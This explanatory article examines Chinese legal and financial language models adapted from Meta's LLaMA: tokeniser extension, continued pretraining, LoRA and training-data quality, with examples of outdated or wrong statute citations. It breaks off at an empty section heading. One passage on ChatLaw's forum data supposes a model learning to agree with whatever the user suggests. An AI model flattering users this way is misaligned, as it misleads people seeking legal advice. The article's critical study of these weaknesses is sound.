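# Chinese legal and financial language models built on English base models, and how far they can be relied on

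## What these models are and why they began with English ones

Chinese legal and financial language models are computer programs that answer questions, summarise documents and draft text in Chinese about law or finance. A user might ask one whether her employer can dismiss her without notice, or have it condense a bank's annual report. The open projects in this field mostly date from 2023 onwards. Many of the early ones started with LLaMA, which the American company Meta had trained mostly on English text, or a model derived from it, rather than with a Chinese model. Their developers taught the model Chinese if nobody had already done so, then trained it further on Chinese statutes, court judgments or financial material.

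### How such a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or, in Chinese, often a single character. Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The model computes these probabilities using numbers called weights, or parameters. Model names usually give the number of parameters, so "7B" means seven billion. Training adjusts the weights so that the token that came next in the training text gets a higher probability. This makes wording that recurs in the training text more probable, but it does not store a statute as a document that the model can look up.

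Training a model from scratch takes more than a trillion tokens and a great deal of computing, so most specialised projects start from one that is already trained, called the base model. They then train it further in two ways. Continued pretraining continues the original task of predicting the next token, using raw text from the new field, such as court judgments. Instruction tuning uses questions paired with example answers, so that the model responds to a request instead of continuing it.

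*ChatLaw* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2023), a paper on the Peking University legal model of the same name, prints some of the question-and-answer pairs used to train it. One question asks whether someone who works ten hours a day exceeds the weekly limit. The answer cites Article 36 of the Labour Law, which sets limits of eight hours a day and 44 a week, and concludes that he does. A model trained on many such pairs learns the form of legal advice, which is to name the law, cite the article and draw a conclusion. But the conclusion in this example does not follow, because ten hours a day over four days is only 40 hours. Training on the pair reinforces the faulty inference as well as the citation.

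Hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported. In law, it may be an article number with the wrong content or a judgment that no court gave. In finance, suppose an investor asks a model for a listed bank's net profit last quarter, but the figure never appeared in the training text. Sentences that begin "net profit was" nearly always continue with a number, so the model produces one, probably in the right units and of a believable size, which makes it look like a correct figure.

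### Why teams started from LLaMA

When Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, researchers could for the first time get the weights of a strong model small enough for a university to train further. Most publicly available models then centred on English, as Fei, Shen and colleagues (2023) note in their paper introducing LawBench, a set of tests for models on Chinese law. Chinese developers could therefore either train a new model from scratch on mainly Chinese text or, for far less money, enlarge the vocabulary of an English model and tune it on Chinese instructions.

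Cui and colleagues give a more specific reason, that no commercially available Chinese model exceeded 13 billion parameters when they began. This explains ChatLaw's later 33-billion-parameter version better than the first one. In their introduction they name OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction of Meta's LLaMA, as their starting point, but in their account of the training they name Ziya-LLaMA-13B, a Chinese-trained descendant of LLaMA. Neither model exceeds 13 billion parameters.

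The licensing argument also holds only in part. Meta licensed the first LLaMA for non-commercial research only. As a result, the team behind LaWGPT, a legal model from Nanjing University, publishes only the small set of weights it added, and users must obtain the original weights themselves, according to SourcePulse's *LaWGPT by pengxiao-song*, an automatic summary of the project. The team also forbids commercial use and any use in real legal matters. The developer of Cornucopia, a financial model, advertises it as open for commercial use, but the model's own page, *聚宝盆*, lists Meta's LLaMA-7B as its base. A firm would therefore have to check whether commercial use is allowed before deploying it. Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, did allow most commercial use, and two months later the Chinese financial technology company Du Xiaoman had built a financial model on it.

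Confidentiality favours open weights too. Lai, Gan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Large Language Models in Law* that court papers can contain personal details and criminal histories. A bank's loan files can contain similar information. A firm that holds the weights can run the model on its own machines without sending data to an outside company. This does not always require a lot of hardware. SourcePulse's *XuanYuan by Duxiaoman-DI* lists a compressed version of Du Xiaoman's 70-billion-parameter model that runs on a single graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. These advantages apply to open weights of any origin, so they favoured English models only while the strongest open weights were English.

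Even in 2023, teams could choose a small Chinese base model instead of an English one. Lai and colleagues list nine Chinese legal projects and their base models. Three are built at least partly on LLaMA, and four on the Chinese-developed GLM family, mostly on ChatGLM-6B, which has only six billion parameters.

### The main projects

The table lists the projects that matter most here. An asterisk marks a Chinese base model; those entries serve as comparisons.

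| Project | Developer | Date | Base model | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaWGPT | Nanjing University | May 2023 | Chinese-LLaMA-7B; later Chinese-Alpaca-Plus-7B | Law |
| Lawyer LLaMA | Peking University | April 2023 | LLaMA | Law |
| ChatLaw-13B and 33B | Peking University | mid-2023 | Ziya-LLaMA-13B; Anima-33B | Law |
| Cornucopia | A single developer | April 2023 | LLaMA-7B | Finance |
| XuanYuan-70B | Du Xiaoman | September 2023 | Llama 2 70B | Finance |
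| XuanYuan3-70B | Du Xiaoman | September 2024 | Llama 3 70B | Finance |
| Fuzi.mingcha* | Shandong University | 2023 | ChatGLM | Law |
| ChatLaw2-MoE* | Peking University | 2024 | InternLM | Law |
| InternLM-Law* | InternLM project | January 2025 | InternLM | Law |

Several of these bases are themselves adaptations. Chinese-LLaMA is LLaMA with Chinese added, so LaWGPT is the result of two rounds of adaptation, and some of its differences from LLaMA have nothing to do with law. One project name can also cover several models. The release notes in *LaWGPT* (2023) list three versions in seven weeks, built on two different bases. LawGPT_zh, built on ChatGLM-6B, is a separate project. The hosting service Featherless lists the bases of Du Xiaoman's two financial models in *Duxiaoman-DI/XuanYuan-70B* (2023) and *Llama3 XuanYuan3 70B* (2024).

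Legal models have since moved towards Chinese base models, and ChatLaw is one project that made the change. In July 2023 TechNode reported that its 33-billion-parameter version reasoned well but struggled to answer in Chinese, because its base had seen too little of the language. The developers, Cui, Ning and colleagues (2024), concede in *Chatlaw* that this version sometimes slips into English. Their latest version uses the architecture of InternLM, a Chinese family of models. *InternLM-Law* (2025) describes another legal model from the same family. There is less evidence of a shift in finance. The most recently updated models on Du Xiaoman's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Duxiaoman DI, are XuanYuan3 (September 2024) and a preview model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 (January 2025), so the company was still building on Meta's models long after the ChatLaw team had switched.

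Few of these projects show signs of upkeep. Cornucopia's single developer last changed the code on 30 June 2023, two months after creating the project, according to *awesome-llama* on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Ecosyste.ms dates Lawyer LLaMA's last change to 28 August 2024 and counts no contributions in the year to spring 2026. Its *ChatLaw* record gives 4 January 2025 as that project's last change, but the record dates from February 2025 and would miss anything later. SourcePulse listed LaWGPT as inactive in April 2026, about a year after its last change, and XuanYuan as inactive in February 2026, after ten months without one. A company can keep working in private while its public repository is quiet, and Du Xiaoman may well be doing so. The public weights, however, reflect the law and the market as they stood when training ended.

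### Why law and finance are hard

That matters because law and finance both keep changing after a model is trained. Mainland China has a civil-law system, in which judges must base their decisions on statutes and codes. Fei and colleagues say they built separate Chinese tests because knowing and applying the articles of these laws matters more in such a system than studying precedent. The Supreme People's Court also issues judicial interpretations, which set out how courts are to apply a statute. Legislators and the court regularly revise these statutes and interpretations.

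For example, since 1 July 2024 the Company Law has given shareholders of a new limited liability company at most five years to pay in the capital they subscribed. Previously, the company's articles of association could set almost any date. A model whose training ended in 2023 may reproduce the old rule perfectly, including the article number, and give a founder advice that is now wrong.

An answer can also mix old law with new. Cui and colleagues demonstrate ChatLaw's search function with the example of a user whose photograph someone has misused online. The function returns Article 36 of the Tort Liability Law of 2009 together with an article of the Civil Code, which had replaced that law on 1 January 2021, more than two years before the paper. The Code keeps much of the old article's substance, so the advice might still be sound, but a lawyer who copied the old citation into a court filing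 would be citing a law no longer in force.

"Chinese law" is also ambiguous. Hong Kong kept the common law after 1997, so its courts follow earlier judgments, and its ordinances exist in English and Chinese. Taiwan has its own codes and courts and writes in traditional characters. The general time limit for suing over an unpaid loan, for example, is three years on the mainland (two until October 2017), six in Hong Kong for an ordinary contract claim and fifteen in Taiwan. A model trained on text from all three places can therefore answer a question asked in Chinese with a real limit from the wrong place.

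The projects in the table deal with mainland law, and their results do not carry over to Taiwan. Qin and Sun (2024), in *Exploring the Nexus of Large Language Models and Legal Systems*, sensibly give Taiwan its own heading. But the only model they list there, LexGPT, got its legal training from the Pile of Law, a largely American collection of English-language material, so it is weak evidence of how any model handles Taiwan's codes.

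Financial information goes out of date quickly. A statute may stand for years, whereas share prices move by the second, interest rates change at short notice and listed companies report every quarter. XuanYuan-70B dates from September 2023, so its original weights cannot contain any company results for 2024. Such a model can usefully retain material that changes more slowly, such as accounting terms, how a bond works and what a prospectus must disclose. Even this material can become outdated. In May 2023 the National Financial Regulatory Administration replaced the China Banking and Insurance Regulatory Commission, so older training text refers to a regulator that no longer exists.

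### More accurate, or harder to catch?

Training on a field's own texts ought to help, since half a million judgments expose a model to the vocabulary of Chinese courts far more often than LLaMA's training did. In 2023 Fei and colleagues tested 51 models, nine of them legal, and found that legal models usually did better than their base models, although general models still took the top six places. Those rankings are now out of date, as by 2024 the *Chatlaw* team reported that its InternLM version beat GPT-4, a general model from March 2023, on the same tests.

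The same training also teaches a model to write like an expert. A general model with a weak grasp of Chinese law may give a vague or clumsy answer, which warns the reader that it could be wrong. After tuning on thousands of expert-style replies, the model cites an article and states a conclusion whether or not the article supports it. Cui and colleagues noted early on that people expect fine-tuning on a field's knowledge to give satisfactory results, yet an early legal model that they call LawGPT still produced many hallucinations. Specialisation may make these systems' answers more accurate, make their wrong answers harder to spot, or do both. A test that only counts correct answers would detect only the first effect.

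## Teaching an English model to read and write Chinese

A team that starts from LLaMA has to teach the model Chinese before teaching it Chinese law. Meta trained the first LLaMA on about 1.4 trillion tokens. Wikipedia was the only deliberately multilingual source, and *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), a study of what can be inferred about training data from tokenisers, lists the 20 Wikipedia languages included. All of them use Latin or Cyrillic letters, so any Chinese must have come from the general web pages, books and code.

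The best-documented conversion is Chinese-LLaMA, which LaWGPT and others are built on. Cui, Yang and Yao (2023) describe it in *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca*. They found that the original LLaMA could understand some basic Chinese but had little ability to write it.

### How LLaMA splits a Chinese sentence

A tokeniser is the program that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. LLaMA's tokeniser has a fixed list of 32,000 tokens, of which only about 700 are Chinese. When a character is missing from the list, the tokeniser splits it into the bytes that computers use to store it. Most Chinese characters take three bytes, so a missing character usually becomes three tokens.

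Cui, Yang and Yao give the example of a 28-character Chinese sentence about artificial intelligence, which LLaMA's tokeniser turns into 35 tokens. The tokeniser uses one token for each character in its vocabulary and three for each character that is missing. It has 25 of the sentence's characters but lacks 哲, 融 and 叉, and it adds one token to mark the start of the text. The extended Chinese-LLaMA tokeniser uses 16 tokens for the same sentence because it has single tokens for whole words such as 人工智能 (artificial intelligence).

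Article 509 of the Civil Code contains a sentence that matters in most contract disputes: 当事人应当按照约定全面履行自己的义务。 ("The parties shall fully perform their obligations as agreed.") It has 19 characters, counting the full stop. LLaMA's tokeniser needs at least 20 tokens for it, including the start marker, plus two more for each character missing from its vocabulary. If characters are missing at the same rate as in the printed example, the total is about 24. A tokeniser with all the common words in its vocabulary could split the sentence into 当事人 / 应当 / 按照 / 约定 / 全面 / 履行 / 自己 / 的 / 义务 / 。, which makes 11 tokens with the start marker.

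Shorter token sequences save money because the model runs once for every token it writes. Cui and Yao (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation*, measured the reduction on the whole Chinese Wikipedia. The Llama 2 version of the extended tokeniser produced 44% fewer tokens than Meta's own, compared with 54% fewer in the single printed sentence.

The tokeniser also determines how much text fits into the context length, the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. Cui, Yang and Yao ran their models with a limit of 2,048 tokens. At the rates in their example, that is about 1,600 Chinese characters with the old tokeniser and 3,600 with the new one, so a 3,000-character contract would fit only with the new one.

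Splitting characters into bytes also makes learning harder. A model represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. The characters 哲 (as in "philosophy") and 叉 (as in "fork") have unrelated meanings, but both begin with the byte E5, so they share that byte's vector. Byte tokens also help to spell words in other languages. If 当事人 ("party") has its own token, the model can store what it learns about parties in a single vector.

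### Adding Chinese tokens and training them

Cui, Yang and Yao first trained a separate tokeniser with 20,000 tokens on general Chinese text and merged its vocabulary with LLaMA's. About 2,000 of the tokens were already in LLaMA's vocabulary, so the merged vocabulary has 49,953. Under this method, legal and financial terms get their own tokens only if they are common in general text.

LLaMA uses one table to turn each input token into a vector and another to score each token as a possible next one. Each new token needs a new row in both tables. The 2023 paper does not give the starting values of these rows. In their later work, Cui and Yao split each new token into pieces with the old tokeniser and started its vector at the average of the pieces' vectors, which they found worked better than random numbers.

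The next step is continued pretraining on Chinese text. For the first 7B version, the team initially froze everything except the token vectors, so that the new vectors could adjust without disturbing the rest of the model. It then trained additional weights with LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix *W* frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that an input *x* produces *Wx* + *BAx*. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, the team's setting meant training 65,536 weights instead of about 16.8 million. The team dropped the first stage for its other versions because it was less efficient.

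The basic versions used 20 gigabytes of general Chinese text and the "Plus" versions used 120 gigabytes, or about 30 billion tokens. The team cut this text into blocks of 512 tokens, roughly 900 characters, so this stage of training never used a longer continuous passage.

Instruction tuning on two to four million examples then turned Chinese-LLaMA into Chinese-Alpaca. The examples included translations and answers generated by ChatGPT. The team added material on science and medicine for Chinese-Alpaca-Plus, which LaWGPT later built on, but does not mention any on law or finance.

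The table gives the percentage of correct answers on C-Eval, a set of Chinese multiple-choice exams in 52 subjects. The prompts contained no worked examples, and guessing would score 25%. The results are from 2023, and later models score far higher.

| Model | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 26.7 | 28.5 |
| Chinese-LLaMA | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-Plus | 26.8 | 27.8 |
| Chinese-Alpaca | 30.7 | 36.7 |
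| Chinese-Alpaca-Plus | 36.4 | 41.5 |

Continued pretraining in Chinese hardly changed the scores, although the 13B model gained about four points when the prompt included five worked examples. Most of the improvement came with instruction tuning. The LaWGPT team therefore began legal training for its first version with a model that did little better than guessing on general Chinese exams.

### The variants that later projects inherited

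Other teams changed or skipped parts of this procedure. To build Ziya-LLaMA-13B, the base of ChatLaw's first version, the Shenzhen research institute IDEA added about 7,000 common Chinese characters to the vocabulary instead of whole words. It then continued pretraining on roughly 110 billion tokens of mixed Chinese and English. With every character on the list, Article 509's sentence takes 20 tokens, so this vocabulary avoids splitting characters into bytes but shortens the text less than one with whole words.

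In *Chinese-Vicuna*, Fan, Lu and Tian (2025) tuned LLaMA on nearly 700,000 instructions without adding new vocabulary or continuing pretraining. (One sentence in the paper mentions extended token embeddings, but nothing in the training set-up matches it.) They used LoRA, which changed about 0.1% of the weights. Training the 7B model took about two and a half days on four consumer graphics cards. To save memory, the team cut each training example off at 256 tokens, or only about 200 Chinese characters for the question and answer together.

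Anima-33B is Guanaco-33B, an English-centred chat model derived from LLaMA, tuned on the same set of instructions. Anima-33B had no continued pretraining in Chinese, and it is the base of the ChatLaw version that slips into English.

Fan and colleagues also made a legal version of Chinese-Vicuna and judge that it performs well, but their evidence is a handful of sample answers. One of these cites Article 306 of the Contract Law as the basis for damages for false statements. That article dealt with how a shipper must package goods, and the Civil Code had already replaced the Contract Law. The legal training also affected ordinary conversation. When a user asked the model to play a kitten and then asked what it liked to do, it answered that, as a lawyer, it spent its days serving clients.

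### What carries over, and whether new tokens help

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LLaMA Beyond English*, tested whether all this retraining was necessary. They trained the original LLaMA on half a billion tokens of Chinese without changing its vocabulary, and compared it with Chinese-LLaMA-Plus, which had seen 60 times as much. After tuning both on the same Chinese instructions, they had GPT-4 score the answers from 0 to 3. With 1,000 instructions, the model with the original vocabulary scored 1.56 and Chinese-LLaMA-Plus 1.24. They write that the first model also led with 950,000 instructions, but by their own figures it scored 2.40 and Chinese-LLaMA-Plus 2.41.

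They also ran a fairer comparison between two copies of LLaMA. Both were trained on the same half-billion tokens and 950,000 instructions, but only one had new vocabulary. That copy scored 2.28 overall, against 2.40 for the other. The gap was wider on accuracy, at 1.59 against 1.81.

Cui and Yao found the same thing when they tested vocabulary extension, a practice they had helped to establish. They trained two copies of Mixtral, a mostly English model from the French company Mistral, on identical Chinese text, and extended the vocabulary of one. The extension cut the number of tokens by a third but lowered the C-Eval score from 54.2 to 48.9. Instruction tuning reduced the gap to 2.5 points. New tokens start almost untrained, and seven billion tokens of Chinese were evidently too few to correct this. Zhao and colleagues say that new vocabulary may help when a model is trained on trillions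 of tokens, though they consider training at that scale closer to retraining than to transfer.

Both studies also found that a modest amount of Chinese text adds little knowledge. Zhao and colleagues found that even 100 billion tokens made no clear difference to LLaMA-7B's results on Chinese exams. LLaMA-13B and Llama 2 7B, with no additional Chinese training, both scored higher on C-Eval than that retrained model. Mixtral's C-Eval score barely changed after Chinese pretraining, going from 54.6 to 54.2.

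Fluency, however, improved quickly. In the version of LLaMA that Zhao and colleagues tuned on 1,000 instructions, training on half a billion tokens of Chinese raised the fluency score from 1.19 to 2.07 but accuracy only from 0.48 to 0.74. A lawyer who judges such a model by its prose would overestimate how much it has learned. Large-scale instruction tuning narrowed these differences between the models.

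Some evidence suggests that reasoning carries over from English. Cui, Yang and Yao asked their models whether a kilogram of cotton or a kilogram of iron is heavier. The 7B and 13B Plus models answered that the cotton is lighter, while the 33B model got it right after training on a sixth as much Chinese text. Cui, Yang and Yao suggest that the 33B model inherited the ability from LLaMA, because reasoning depends relatively little on language. But the test cannot show whether the model did better because of what it inherited or because it is larger. Zhao and colleagues found that in 2% to 5% of answers from lightly tuned models, the text switched language partway through a sentence and still made sense, which suggests that LLaMA had already linked words for the same idea across languages.

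### Where the conversion goes wrong

Training on Chinese alone can badly damage a model's English. Zhao and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts a text. After half a billion tokens of Chinese, LLaMA's perplexity fell from 10.2 to 5.2 on Chinese text but rose from 14.7 to 198.8 on English. Open Chinese LLaMA, whose developers mixed English and code into 100 billion tokens of training text, scored 15.0 on English.

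General skills can suffer as well. Cui and Yao saw Mixtral's score on a set of English maths problems drop from 57.6 to zero because the model no longer wrote the marker that the grading program required. Instruction tuning brought the score back to 55.7, so most of the skill had survived. The loss of skill with long documents matters more to people who work with judgments and annual reports. On a test of long Chinese texts and code, the average score fell from 41.4 to 23.3. It rose to 48.1 after instruction tuning but remained below the 52.5 of Mistral's own tuned version.

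*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) reports a related loss in Llama 2 7B. Within the first few steps of training on Basque without any English, the model lost its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Developers usually mix in English to prevent such losses, but the proportion varies widely. *SambaLingo* (2024) uses three parts of the new language to one part English for Llama 2, whereas *Towards Effective and Efficient Continual Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2024) uses one part Chinese to four parts English for Llama 3.

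It is harder to say how much Chinese law these models absorb at this stage, because none of these studies reports how many statutes or judgments its training text contains. Coverage is very likely thin, but this is an inference from LLaMA's sources and the general corpora used to train Chinese-LLaMA. The team that retrained Llama 3 did at least sort its Chinese web pages by topic, including law and policy, and economics and business, so it could control each topic's share.

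Foreign legal concepts may also carry over, though again none of these studies tests for it. Under English and American contract law, a promise is generally binding only if the other side gives something in return (called consideration). China's Civil Code has no such rule. A model that links 合同 with "contract" could still apply the requirement, even while writing fluent Chinese. A financial model could make a similar mistake with colors, since mainland trading screens show rising prices in red and Western ones usually show falling prices in red. *Parameter-Efficient Vocabulary Expansion via Cross-Lingual Embedding Alignment* (2026) proposes a method that might make the problem worse for law, because it permanently ties part of each new token's vector to that of an English word. Testers could check for the problem by asking questions that have different answers under Chinese and American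 law.

### What Llama 3 changed

Llama 2 kept the first LLaMA's tokeniser, but Meta replaced it for Llama 3. Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, including 28,000 added to support languages other than English. Meta reports that adding them reduced the number of tokens needed to encode text and improved results. This is consistent with the Mixtral experiment, because Llama 3 was trained with these tokens from the start.

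The training data grew too. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, 8% of them multilingual, according to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026). The multilingual part is roughly 1.2 trillion tokens, or 40 times the Chinese text used to train Chinese-LLaMA-Plus, but it covers many languages, and Chinese is not one of the eight that Meta officially supports. A team that builds on Llama 3, as Du Xiaoman did for XuanYuan3, has much less reason to add vocabulary but may still need to continue pretraining in Chinese.

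Researchers still change models' vocabularies to adapt them to new languages. *Optimizing LLMs for Italian* (2025) does this with Llama 3.1 8B, and notes that a model with new token vectors often remains weak in the new language until it has trained further on a mixture of both languages. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) reports that most models are still trained mainly on English and are weaker in other languages.

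The economic case for converting English models has weakened, however. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) finds that continued pretraining costs no less than training from scratch for a model meant for one language, even when the aim is to improve the model's grasp of the local culture. A university group with four consumer graphics cards cannot afford to train from scratch, but it can download a model that a Chinese developer has trained on Chinese from the beginning and start legal training immediately.

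## How legal and financial knowledge is trained in

Once a model can handle Chinese, its developers usually train it on law or finance in two stages, first with continued pretraining on raw text and then with instruction tuning on questions and answers. Both stages adjust the model's weights to make it more likely to produce the training text. Neither stage checks whether that text is true, so the model's accuracy depends heavily on the text its developers choose.

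### The two losses

During continued pretraining, the model works through a document and, at every position, gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. The program turns these probabilities into a single number, the loss, which is large when the model predicts badly:

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₀, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *x*ᵢ is the token at position *i*, and the sum covers every token in the document. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next batch of documents.

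Suppose a judgment orders a borrower to repay a loan under Article 675 of the Civil Code. Stock phrases such as "the judgment is as follows" appear in nearly every judgment, so a model trained on judgments soon predicts them almost perfectly. The article number depends on the facts of the case and takes up only a few of the document's several hundred tokens. A model can therefore reach a low loss and write convincing judgments while still being bad at predicting article numbers.

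Instruction tuning uses the same formula, except that the sum covers only the tokens of the answer. The model still reads the question but is not trained to predict it. Every token of the answer is a target, including any mistakes. If the answer cites a repealed statute, the loss falls as the model becomes more likely to cite it.

### What LoRA changes

Adapting an existing model saves a great deal of money. According to FinLoRA, a project that applies LoRA to financial models, training Bloomberg's English financial model from scratch took about a million GPU hours and cost an estimated $3 million. LoRA cuts the cost of adaptation further, because it trains only the thin matrices *B* and *A*. The adapted model then uses

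*W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

in place of the frozen original matrix *W*. The rank *r* is the number of columns in *B* and of rows in *A*, and *α* is a fixed scaling number. *B* starts out as all zeros, so the model is identical to its base when training begins.

LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, each with seven large matrices. Four are in the attention part, which relates tokens to one another, and three are in the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The table shows the number of weights in one layer.

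| Matrices | Original weights | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention matrix (4,096 × 4,096) | 16,777,216 | 131,072 | 65,536 |
| One feed-forward matrix (4,096 × 11,008) | 45,088,768 | 241,664 | 120,832 |
| All seven | 202,375,168 | 1,249,280 | 624,640 |

Even at rank 16, then, LoRA trains only 0.6% as many weights as the original model contains. Developers often adapt fewer matrices than this. The LoRA file for the financial model Cornucopia, published on Hugging Face as *Fin-Alpaca-LoRA-7B-Meta*, is 16.8 megabytes. At four bytes per weight, it holds about 4.2 million weights, which is what rank 8 gives for two attention matrices in each of the 32 layers. Everything this version added to LLaMA's knowledge of finance is in those weights, which amount to 0.06% of the model.

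A small update can still change a model's style thoroughly, because every training answer repeats that style. Thousands of unrelated article numbers and interest rates are probably harder to store, although none of these teams measured how many facts a LoRA file of a given size can hold.

### LaWGPT, from judgments to answers

A team at Nanjing University built LaWGPT on Chinese-Alpaca-Plus-7B, using eight Nvidia V100 graphics processors. For continued pretraining, the team collected 500,000 documents from civil, criminal and administrative law and trained the model on them in a single pass, using LoRA at rank 16.

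The sample document in *LaWGPT* is an appeal ruling in a dispute between a school and a renovation company. The trial court had put the company's loss on surveillance wiring at 32,868.85 yuan, although the company had claimed only 15,600. For this and other errors, the appeal court set aside the judgment and ordered a retrial. Such text can teach a model court vocabulary, the order in which judges set out their reasoning, and the kinds of error that lead to a retrial.

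Training on judgments can also teach a model outdated law. The sample ruling cites Article 177 of the Civil Procedure Law as the basis for ordering a retrial, but that rule was Article 170 until January 2022. A collection of judgments from different years would contain both numbers, and the old one might well be more common. In the printed sample, the year in the case number reads "20xx". If the training copies also hide the year, the model has little evidence of which number is current.

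For instruction tuning, the team combined three sources:

- 200,000 items from an open dataset on criminal charges and legal consultations
- 20,000 questions from JEC-QA, a collection of Chinese bar exam questions
- 80,000 items that ChatGPT produced by rewriting material from the other two

These add up to 300,000, which matches the team's description of the dataset, but its account of the experiments says it trained on 30,000. The smaller figure may be a translation error, since Chinese counts in units of ten thousand and writes 300,000 as "30万", or the team may have used only a tenth of the data. Either way, it made 20 passes through the training set, using LoRA at rank 8. The model therefore saw each answer 20 times but each court document only once, which gave it many chances to learn any wrong answers.

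One of the printed answers is wrong, or at least much too confident. A lender who has repeatedly asked a borrower for repayment without success wants to know how long a court takes to accept a case after the claimant sues, and the whole answer is that the court will accept it the same day. Article 126 of the Civil Procedure Law gives the court seven days to accept a claim that meets the conditions. Under rules the Supreme People's Court issued in 2015, courts should register a claim on the spot if it is clearly in order, but may take up to seven days if they cannot tell immediately. If papers are missing, the seven days start only when the claimant has supplied them. Same-day acceptance is therefore possible but not certain, and a creditor who relied on the answer might mistake a few days' silence for a refusal.

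The rewriting step could not be expected to catch this mistake, because the team's prompt did not ask ChatGPT to check the law. It told ChatGPT to act as a language expert, make the text formal, correct the grammar, make the logic clearer and add polite phrases such as 请问 ("may I ask"). If the same-day answer went through this step, the training data contains the mistake twice, the second time in wording closer to a lawyer's.

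The printed exam item has a different weakness, which is that its answer gives no reason and cites no article. The question is when the Maritime Code applies the law of a ship's flag, and the answer only repeats two of the four options, both correct under the 1992 Code. Items like this train a model to choose an option without teaching it to justify the choice.

The team also put each Chinese training question into a template from Stanford's Alpaca project. The template opens with an English sentence that introduces the instruction. Users have to put their own questions into the same template to match the training.

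### Exam answers, expert answers and forum posts

*Lawyer LLaMA* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) looked more closely at the quality of its training answers. Huang and colleagues continued pretraining Chinese-LLaMA on text from Chinese court websites, including judgments, statutes, judicial interpretations, court news and articles that explain the law to the public. They mixed in general Chinese and English text so that the model would keep its other skills. They then tuned it on about 50,000 general instructions in Chinese, followed by bar exam questions and consultations about marriage.

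The pretraining helped the model tell similar criminal charges apart, but did not make it a dependable source of statutes. Huang and colleagues found that even after repeated training on legal articles, the model might cite an irrelevant one or replace a legal term with a near-synonym that has a quite different legal meaning. Such a substitution could be costly in a contract. A seller who takes a 定金 and then breaks the contract generally owes the buyer double the amount, whereas a 订金, which is pronounced the same way, is only an advance payment and carries no such penalty.

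For the exam questions, the team needed explanations as well as answers, because JEC-QA has none. It tried three methods:

| Method | Items | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT answers the question and explains | 42,000 | About a quarter of the conclusions are wrong |
| ChatGPT receives the right answer and explains it | 6,000 | The explanation may be illogical or cite the wrong law |
| Legal experts write the explanation | 850 | Too expensive to do on a large scale |

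The team prints all three versions of the answer to the question of whether it is robbery when a thief on a motorcycle grabs someone's property, the victim will not let go, and the thief drags it away by force. With the first method, ChatGPT classifies the act as theft and cites the placeholder "Article X" of the Criminal Law. With the second, it reaches the right conclusion because the prompt contains it, but cites Article 264, which covers theft, instead of Article 263, which covers robbery. The expert explains how snatching becomes robbery when the offender uses force, and quotes a Supreme People's Court opinion on exactly this situation.

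The second version is arguably the most dangerous to train on, because a developer who checks only the conclusions would keep it, and the model would learn to cite the wrong article for a correct conclusion.

Three annotators with legal backgrounds then ranked models trained on each set, using 37 real questions about marriage. The model trained on the 850 expert explanations ranked first, ahead of the one trained on 42,000 from ChatGPT. The team also compared the two ChatGPT methods, using 6,000 items for each. In 41% of comparisons, the annotators preferred the model whose training data started from the right answers. They preferred the other model in 28%, and the rest were draws. These results suggest that developers should judge a training set by its number of correct answers rather than its total size. However, the test covers only one area of law and ChatGPT as it was in 2023, so it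 does not show that current models would produce equally poor explanations.

The same team used ChatGPT to write about 16,000 marriage consultations, meant to teach the model to advise a client in plain language, analyse the facts and ask about missing ones. ChatGPT tended to cite articles of law that were outdated or did not exist, so the team retrieved articles and put them in the prompt. This reduces invented citations in the training data, although the retrieved articles may be irrelevant.

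Cui and colleagues built ChatLaw's training data from legal news, social media posts, forum discussions, statutes, judicial interpretations, real consultations and bar exam questions, and used ChatGPT to make additional items. They removed short and incoherent answers, then tuned Ziya-LLaMA-13B with LoRA.

Consultations and forum posts show a model how ordinary people describe their problems, which it cannot learn from statutes. But people on forums sometimes give bad advice, and a filter that removes short or incoherent answers will miss wrong answers that are long and coherent. In one of the printed consultations, the user asks when lawyers should reduce or waive their fees for clients who cannot pay, and suggests three kinds of case. The answer agrees with all three and cites no rule. A model trained on many such answers could learn to agree with whatever the user suggests.

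The exam answers are more careful, but they become outdated. One cites Article 55 of the Civil Procedure Law for the rule that when an environmental group has already brought a public-interest lawsuit, prosecutors may support it but cannot join as co-plaintiffs. The team published this training item in mid-2023, but the rule had become Article 58 in January 2022, and Article 55 now deals with joint lawsuits.

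*WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a legal model from Zhejiang University, built on the Chinese base model Baichuan-7B, whose developers used a dictionary to replace old legal terms in the training answers with those of the Civil Code. This works only where the rule itself has stayed the same. The old Marriage Law made a marriage void if one spouse had an illness that medically ruled out marriage. Under the Civil Code, a spouse can instead ask a court to annul the marriage if the other concealed a serious illness before the wedding. An answer based on the old rule would still be wrong after its terms were replaced, and it would be harder to recognise as outdated.

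LuWen's team also used mostly general training material, to preserve the model's other abilities. Only 20% of the 200 gigabytes of pretraining text and 30% of the 100,000 instructions are legal.

### XuanYuan, one company on several bases

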